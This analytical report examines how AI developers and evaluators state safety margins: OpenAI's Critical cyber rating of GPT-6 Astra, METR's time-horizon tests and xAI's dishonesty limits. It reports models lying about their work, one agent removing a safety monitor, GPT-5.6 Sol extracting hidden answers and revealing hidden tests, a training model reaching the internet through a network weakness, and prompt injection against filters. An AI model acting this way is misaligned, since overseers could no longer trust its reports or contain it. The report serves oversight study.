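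On 1 September OpenAI published its reasons for the Critical designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the test was saturated and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, it built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took full control far more often than Sol while writing much less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

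The expert-led assessments were closer to the wording of the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results make it hard to argue that Astra was still well below Critical, but they don't quite match the definition. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's post describes one browser, one operating system and the V8 tests. The threshold also refers to work without human intervention, and it isn't clear how much the experts steered the model. OpenAI had to generalise from a few successes, which was safer than waiting for proof on "many" systems while the model got better at attacking them.

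The post also doesn't show how far past the Critical threshold Astra was. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed one threshold, it could test for the next, but OpenAI has no cybersecurity threshold above Critical. A successor ten times as good at finding flaws would get the same label as Astra, and approvers would need some other way to notice that Astra's safeguards might not be enough for it.

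### The instruction to halt

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development, slowed some of it and carried on with the rest, which is not a halt in any plain sense.

OpenAI did not mention the instruction when it announced the designation. It wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", which is the framework's general rule for this level. It said it had delayed parts of the work while it strengthened the protections, and that these now reduced the risk enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards in place. The framework actually says "halt", though "slow" better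 describes what OpenAI did.

The first of two arguments that OpenAI followed its policy depends on the word "specified". On this reading, OpenAI had to stop only until it had written down adequate standards, and because it was already applying stricter ones by 7 August, the halt could have been very short. But on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests the standard was still in progress, and some Astra training was going on at the time. OpenAI also hasn't said which of these requirements make up the Critical standard.

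The other defence is that the instruction applies only once a model is Critical, and OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until around 1 September, when it already had the safeguards. This fits the instruction's wording but is hard to reconcile with the governance framework's one example of a safety margin. If OpenAI had applied that example on 7 August, Astra would have counted as Critical from that day. The 2025 framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, so the company had to act before it was sure. It did so by restricting the work, but it did not treat Astra as Critical while in doubt, even though it had treated models as High when it had similar doubts.

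OpenAI could classify a model as High as a precaution and still sell it with added safeguards, but a precautionary classification of Critical could have stopped the company's most important project.

A complete halt would also stop safety work, which is a good argument against one. Staff need to run a model to find out how it misbehaves and whether the monitors catch it, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. But then the framework should distinguish the work that has to stop from the work that may continue. OpenAI seems to have known that the text needed attention, because in 2025 it said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but no update appeared before Astra.

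If approvers had read in the spring that Sol was probably one model away from Critical, they could have settled the Critical standard before anyone trained the next model, and the argument about "halt" would not have come up. OpenAI gave itself this kind of advance notice for biology in June 2025. It may have made similar forecasts about cybersecurity internally, but the public learned of the problem only after Astra existed.

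The improved research environment also had less room for error than OpenAI must have hoped. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a model in training used a weakness in the network's address system to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

### Measuring the safeguards

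After OpenAI had called Astra Critical, the release depended on residual risk. The company published more numbers about this than about capability.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. The share of successful requests therefore fell by nearly a factor of five, from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals alone would still be a weak defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight different jailbreaks would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers, investigates suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. The 91.5% measures only the model's refusals, and an approver would want the success rate against all the defences together.

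OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat. It gave the model the hardest tasks from the exercise behind the Hugging Face break-in and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. Zero in 50 would be compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 6%, and zero in 500 with one of about 0.6%. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of temptation. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

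Monitoring is easier to express as a margin, because both the danger and the response take time. The margin is the time a model would need to cause serious harm minus the time OpenAI needs to stop it. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its systems flagged something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity, so a model could continue for an hour. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so nearly all the delay was in noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI has published parts of its response time, but not how long a model would need to cause serious harm.

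In all of these cases, the reader gets a measurement without the level it had to reach. The approvers may have known that level, but readers of the public announcement can't tell whether Astra passed narrowly or easily. If the required refusal rate was 90%, for instance, Astra passed by 1.5 points, and if it was 80%, Astra passed by 11.5 points.

OpenAI reduced the remaining risk mainly by limiting who could use the strongest functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get them first. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. The published capability results come from the less restricted configuration, so as long as the restrictions held, ordinary users got a weaker tool than the scores suggest.

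Restricting access is probably the most convincing part of the case for release, because a known group of testers is easier to watch than millions of customers. The restriction also creates commercial pressure to widen access, since the restricted functions are the ones OpenAI most wants to sell to defenders. Fortune (2026) described defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for the company and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Each time OpenAI widens access, the restriction will provide less safety, and approvers can track that loss only if someone has estimated how much safety it provided at first.

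They also depend on the staff who do the estimating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar it missed

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The problem this time was the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not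 accurately disclose what it had done.

The public standard therefore requires a model to do only what the user has authorised and to tell the truth about what it did. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for either requirement, nor did it publish the results for GPT-6.1 Astra or the model before it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, because it gave up less often when a task became hard. This persistence may be related to the safety concerns, since a model that refuses to give up is more likely to try something it wasn't allowed to do, but OpenAI has not said that this was the cause.

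Without figures, readers can judge the size of the shortfall only from descriptions, which differ. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* described "systemic issues with deceptive behavior" and "troubling declines". Either description could fit a model that misreports its work in 2% of tests when the limit is 1%, or one that does so in 20%. OpenAI's plan to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6 is a little more informative, because it suggests that OpenAI thought more training could fix the problem.

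The decision is still good evidence that the standard can stop a release. A company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to cancel a major release on the eve of its own developer conference. The decision also shows why the margin on the previous release mattered. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model four weeks earlier, and the next version was worse on at least some of the same qualities. A small decline would explain the failure if GPT-6 Astra had passed narrowly, but if it had passed comfortably, something in the new training had gone badly wrong. Approvers would want to know which had happened before they accepted a retrained version.

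### A new framework, and a proposal for a number

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as in release, and to reflect the capabilities of future models. It does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. OpenAI did not mention safety margins in the August post, so it is not yet clear whether the new framework will state distances, error or an accepted level of doubt.

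Some of the likely contents have come out separately. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training and not the use of finished models. They also recommend that developers track how often models recognise a test and set levels that would block further training. If the developer reports both, approvers would have a measured value and a limit for one of the harder sources of error.

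By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it went to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model before release. The new wording leaves unclear which judgements the group reviews, though it may only mean that the group does not review every step in training.

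OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. These are presumably the sort of tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so Transluce's findings could give approvers an independent view of how much the tests miss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to giving a measured distance. On 22 November he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The figures he published are logarithms of perplexity, measured on internal OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training.

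| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| A model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

If these are natural logarithms, a model at 0.76 is on average about as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing between 2.1 equally likely options. More usefully, the scale shows that this model is 0.06 to 0.08 away from the range where OpenAI expects the next big change. GPT-4 was 0.08 away from GPT-3.5, so an approver could read this as a warning that the next change is close, no further off than the step between those two models.

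Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In the earlier formula, a limit would be *T* and a model's perplexity would be *x*, and the subtraction would be reversed because lower perplexity means more ability. The weak point is the uncertainty *U*, because letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so two models at 0.76 could differ a lot in what they can do. Perplexity also doesn't directly predict ability at particular tasks, such as breaking into a browser, and the scores depend on the text a company uses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

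OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a related principle, that companies should show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability limit. To follow it, a company has to know in advance that a model will cross the limit. Perplexity might help because staff can measure it during training. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical from a few days of tests after the model had been built.

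## METR: an outside evaluator states the distance in hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests AI models for their developers before release and measures ability in hours of skilled human work. When it assessed an OpenAI model in November 2025, it reported the measured value, the statistical error and a worst-case forecast for the next six months. It explained why it thought even the forecast level would not be dangerous. An approver could use these figures to work out how far the model was from a dangerous level and how soon a successor might reach it.

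### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The hours describe how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. METR notes on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

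Since January 2026 METR has used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

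A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

To estimate the error, METR picks groups of related tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction, according to METR (2026). The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for errors in the human timings or a badly chosen curve.

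### GPT-5: room for one more step

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR spent three weeks evaluating the version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's system card gives that model's horizon as about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The horizon of OpenAI's earlier model o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes.

METR considered whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead or sabotage its developers, or replicate itself and survive outside human control. It tentatively judged all of these unlikely "with some margin". According to the GPT-5 system card, these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5, but the card does not give the margin in hours.

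That improvement multiplied the horizon by 1.5, so another of the same size would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, models would reach that level in about four months. At the faster rate of recent years, a doubling every four months, they would reach it in a little over two. These are minimum estimates of the safety margin, since METR did not claim that the danger would begin right after that improvement.

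Three months later, METR identified a weakness in this way of stating a margin. A margin stated this way covers future models only if they are not much more capable, but nobody knows whether a model meets that condition until someone has built and tested it. METR said it would define future forecasts of this kind by calendar time or computing power.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: an upper bound of 20 hours

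In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, and measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 30 minutes.

METR then projected the horizon forward by combining many plausible values for the current horizon with many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had an equally capable model for some time before release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other reasonable forecasting methods, it settled on an upper bound of 20 hours.

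METR wrote that 20 hours was "still below what we consider necessary" for catastrophe through research automation or rogue replication. The real threshold *T* is therefore above 20 hours, but METR did not specify where. An approver does not need to know *T* if the measured value, the error and the expected growth together stay below a level that is clearly safe.

The weakest part of METR's case is the claim that 20 hours is clearly safe. METR argued that a model with that horizon would still fail more than half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. To make researchers ten times as fast, a company would have to automate nearly all of its engineering, because in some areas just checking AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Models also do worse outside tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems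 made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

All of this makes the conclusion plausible, but the step from hours to harm is a judgement, and the interval does not cover it.

METR had two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each. These failures are limited evidence that the model can't complete such projects, because its 50% and 80% horizons imply a success rate of about 16% on a 20-hour task. A model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 17% of the time if the attempts were independent.

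### How long the margin would last

Horizons grow by multiplication, so counting the margin in doublings makes sense. The margin from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is 2.9 doublings (*M*), and the top of the interval is 1.1 doublings above the estimate (*U*). The ratio *M*/*U* is 2.6, which is comfortable.

But the ratio depends on how METR scored the runs. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and had found seven tasks that appeared to be faulty. When it counted those runs as successes and removed those tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes and the top of the interval to 17.4 hours. If 17.4 hours is the highest plausible value, *U* grows to 2.7 doublings and the ratio falls to 1.1. METR thought even this result was far from concerning. That fits its view that *T* is above 20 hours, but a value of 17.4 hours would leave almost no room for growth below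 the bound.

The table shows how long each starting value would take to reach 20 hours. The 89-day rate is a later estimate from METR (2026) and covers progress since 2024 on the enlarged set of tasks.

| Starting value | Factor below 20 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h 42m, the estimate | 7.4 | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
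| 5h 50m, top of the interval | 3.4 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 17h 24m, top of the interval with generous scoring | 1.15 | 6 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

METR's conclusion covered six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April. This suggests that the worst case was not wildly pessimistic, though it was not a direct test of the forecast, because Opus 4.6 came from another company and METR measured it on the larger set of tasks.

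METR's forecast assumed no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, for example that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's approvers are better placed than METR to check these statements, and they would know about a planned jump in computing power. METR did not assess the model's alignment, its usefulness for weapons or its general ability to sabotage OpenAI's work.

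### A scale that changes and runs out

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. An approver who compares a new horizon with the 20-hour bound from November is therefore mixing two scales.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls more slowly, so a strong model's curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals nearly six weeks of progress.

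Other choices affect the estimate more. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this raised the model's success rate above its true level. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Errors in the human timings may also inflate the Opus 4.6 figure. METR's rough correction for them lowers it by 25% to 40%, with a lot of uncertainty.

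The lack of long tasks makes all these problems worse. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours, so the far end of the curve is based on little data. METR warned on its tracker in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

The limit was even lower in November 2025. METR constructed a hypothetical model that matched the best result any real model had achieved on each task, and it scored only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could therefore forecast that a model would reach 20 hours, but it could not reliably measure whether one had.

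Some doublings of task length also add more difficulty than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. Counting in doublings is therefore more defensible for Codex-Max, whose estimate is above 30 minutes, than for older models.

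### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring rule

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with the 20-hour bound from the Codex-Max report, a bound METR did not apply to Sol.

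| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 times lower |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.6 times higher |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 13 times higher |

The rule for scoring cheating can determine whether a model exceeds a developer's limit. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three, and cheats in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A developer whose limit is a 50% success rate on such tasks would clear the model only if it counted cheating as failure.

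The treatment of cheating changed Sol's estimate by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 1.4 for Codex-Max earlier. Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and METR had no even longer tasks on which an honest failure could bring the curve back down.

Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, because most real projects have no hidden answer to copy. Dropping the cheating runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it could not. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even its usual rule does not settle the question, because the top of that interval is twice the old bound. In doublings, *M* is 0.8 and *U* is 1.8, a ratio of 0.45.

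METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

This is a reasonable inference, since a model able to replace a company's researchers would probably stand out on other tests. But it compares Sol with other models, not with the threshold. If the best existing models have moved closer to full automation, so has a model that keeps up with them. The trend also cannot rule out a sudden jump, which is one thing a test before release should detect. An approver who read only the verdict would not know that METR had set aside its main measurement to reach it.

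METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. If detected cheating fell, the horizon would be easier to calculate but not necessarily more trustworthy.

### Newer results, in hours and in pace

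METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on tasks that a program can check may therefore overstate how close a model is to doing a researcher's whole job.

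In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. If he is right, a safety margin measured in benchmark hours understates the real margin.

METR's other recent work points the opposite way. METR studied AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

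Doubling that pace is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. On that scale *M* is 0.1 and *U* is 0.9, so METR's estimate cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. METR may also have used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is a reason to be cautious about any verdict that depends on METR's sense of how many hours are safe.

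### Access and influence on the decision

METR's findings on GPT-5 appeared in OpenAI's system card, so the company had them before release. The schedule for Codex-Max was tight. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on 7 November, which OpenAI afterwards declared final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and METR collected its main results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, five days before it added the model to its public tracker.

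For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release in September. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

None of these arrangements gave METR a vote, and OpenAI has not published how much weight its Safety Advisory Group gives to a time horizon. OpenAI's own finding that Codex-Max was below High on self-improvement agreed with METR's, so the release does not show what the company would have done if METR had objected. With Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reported no such interference, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

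In the November study, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others speed up too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy. Approvers inside Anthropic can presumably see the redacted evidence, but outsiders have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

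Timing limits METR's influence more than access does. Before a model is released, it could automate research or escape control inside the company, or thieves could steal its weights. METR told OpenAI that if METR had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. It wanted developers to assess these risks before or during training, with a margin for further development. The Codex-Max forecast was a step towards that, because OpenAI could consult it before training the next model. The forecast covered six months, ending in May 2026, and METR's June report on Sol did not include a new one.

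## xAI: numerical release criteria and results close to the limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, published in 2025 what the other developers' policies leave out: two test scores that a model had to stay below before release. One limit concerned dishonesty, and that November xAI released a model that met it by a single percentage point, less than the error in the test. By the summer of 2026 xAI had dropped both limits from its policy.

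### The two limits

In a February 2025 draft of its policy, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but it took six. In the meantime, the company released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported that July in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) and the Grok 4 system card are both dated 20 August.

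The framework sets one limit for malicious use and one for loss of control. For malicious use, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark must be below 1 in 2.

Both limits apply to a model's behavior, not its capabilities. A model that knew how to make a weapon would pass if it refused to explain how and told the truth. The framework also lists tests of dangerous knowledge but sets no limit on them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI added filters in response, although no threshold required it to do so.

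The framework also allows exceptions. xAI writes that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a particular benchmark identifies. It assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not name the person or body that approves a release.

### What MASK measures

MASK tests whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie. It has 1,000 questions, according to xAI's cards. Testers first record the model's answer in a scenario where lying is advantageous. They then ask for its belief in a separate scenario and compare the two. In an invented example, a model playing a company's spokesman denies a product recall but confirms it when asked neutrally.

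An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so honest mistakes don't count. But xAI divides the number of lies by the total number of questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. If the model had no consistent belief on a fifth of the questions, a rate of 49% would mean that it lied on 61% of the rest.

The table compares the published rates with the limit. The last column is the margin divided by the standard error, assuming the 1,000 questions are independent.

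| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Margin below 50% | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | 7 points | 4.5 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | −21.9 points | −15 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | 3 points | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | −13 points | −8.5 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | 1 point | 0.6 |
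| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | 4 points | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 23 points | Number of questions not given |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% (rescored test) | No published limit | – |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% (rescored test) | No published limit | – |

### One point below the limit

The closest result is in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With reasoning switched on, the model lied on 49% of the questions. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives

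√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.0158

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the test cannot distinguish Grok 4.1's rate from the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would still score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. If *U* is two standard errors, the ratio *M*/*U* is 0.3. To put a score of 49% two standard errors below the limit, xAI would have needed about 10,000 questions.

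The card gives no interval, and it does not print the limit next to the result.

xAI's rule requires a score below 50% on MASK, and Grok 4.1 scored 49%, so it complied with the rule as written. But the score matters only because the questions represent the many other situations in which someone might press the model to lie, so the sampling error matters too. That error may be larger than 1.6 points if many of the questions resemble one another.

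The margin had also shrunk from 7 points to 1 since Grok 4, and a 6-point rise in the rate is probably too large to be chance. Yet xAI wrote that its honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies". That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but an approver who read only that sentence would have thought the margin was growing.

### Releases over the limit

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It explained that the model was for programming and was not expected to be widely used as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. The card mentions neither the limit nor the clause on benefits.

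The explanation is partly reasonable, since most of the pressure to lie in conversation doesn't arise when a model edits code. But programmers also depend on honest reports. When xAI tested Grok 4.5 as a programming agent, its accounts of its own work were entirely true 84% of the time. Some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies, but either could lead a customer to ship unfinished code.

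Users can switch off Grok 4 Fast's reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports 47% with reasoning, which passed, and 63% without, which failed. The framework does not specify which setting counts. xAI released both and advised developers who particularly need truthful answers to keep reasoning on and add an instruction to be truthful.

### Restricted requests

Outsiders cannot rerun the test behind the 1-in-20 limit. Keeping the test private is reasonable because a list of restricted weapons questions could be useful to an attacker. The Grok 4.1 card includes some related figures for the filter that screens requests before the model answers them.

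| Requests | Missed by the filter | Distance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 2 points |
| Restricted biology, with prompt injection | 20% | −15 points |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 5 points |
| Restricted chemistry, with prompt injection | 12% | −7 points |

Prompt injection here means adding text intended to trick the filter. The framework does not state whether the limit covers such attacks. The model may still refuse a request that the filter misses. To keep the share of biology requests answered below 5% under attack, Grok 4.1 would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the requests that got past the filter. xAI did not publish the share the model refused or the number of requests in the test. A miss rate of 3% is two standard errors below 5% only if the test had at least about 290 requests.

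xAI disclosed in the same card that it had made a mistake in an earlier, broader test of refusals. The test covered six languages, but for previous cards the company had run only the English questions. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had answered 0% of the harmful requests, while Grok 4.1, tested in all six languages, answered 7% with reasoning on. The 1-in-20 limit does not apply to this test, which covers crimes in general. But the mistake could have hidden a difference bigger than the whole margin in the biology test, and a standard error would not have revealed it.

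### Why one half?

xAI has not explained either number. It published the dishonesty limit alongside a result of 43% for a model that was already on sale, and it did not say whether it had chosen the limit before measuring the model. One half is a round number with no obvious link to danger. Nobody has argued that a company can control a model that lies in 49% of these scenarios but not one that lies in 51%.

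It is also unclear how relevant MASK is to the risk of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. A model may lie because it is following instructions to play a role, and a model with hidden goals could answer every MASK question truthfully. The objection is mostly right, but "almost nothing" may be too strong, because people who supervise a model rely partly on what it tells them, and they can rely on it less if it readily contradicts its own beliefs.

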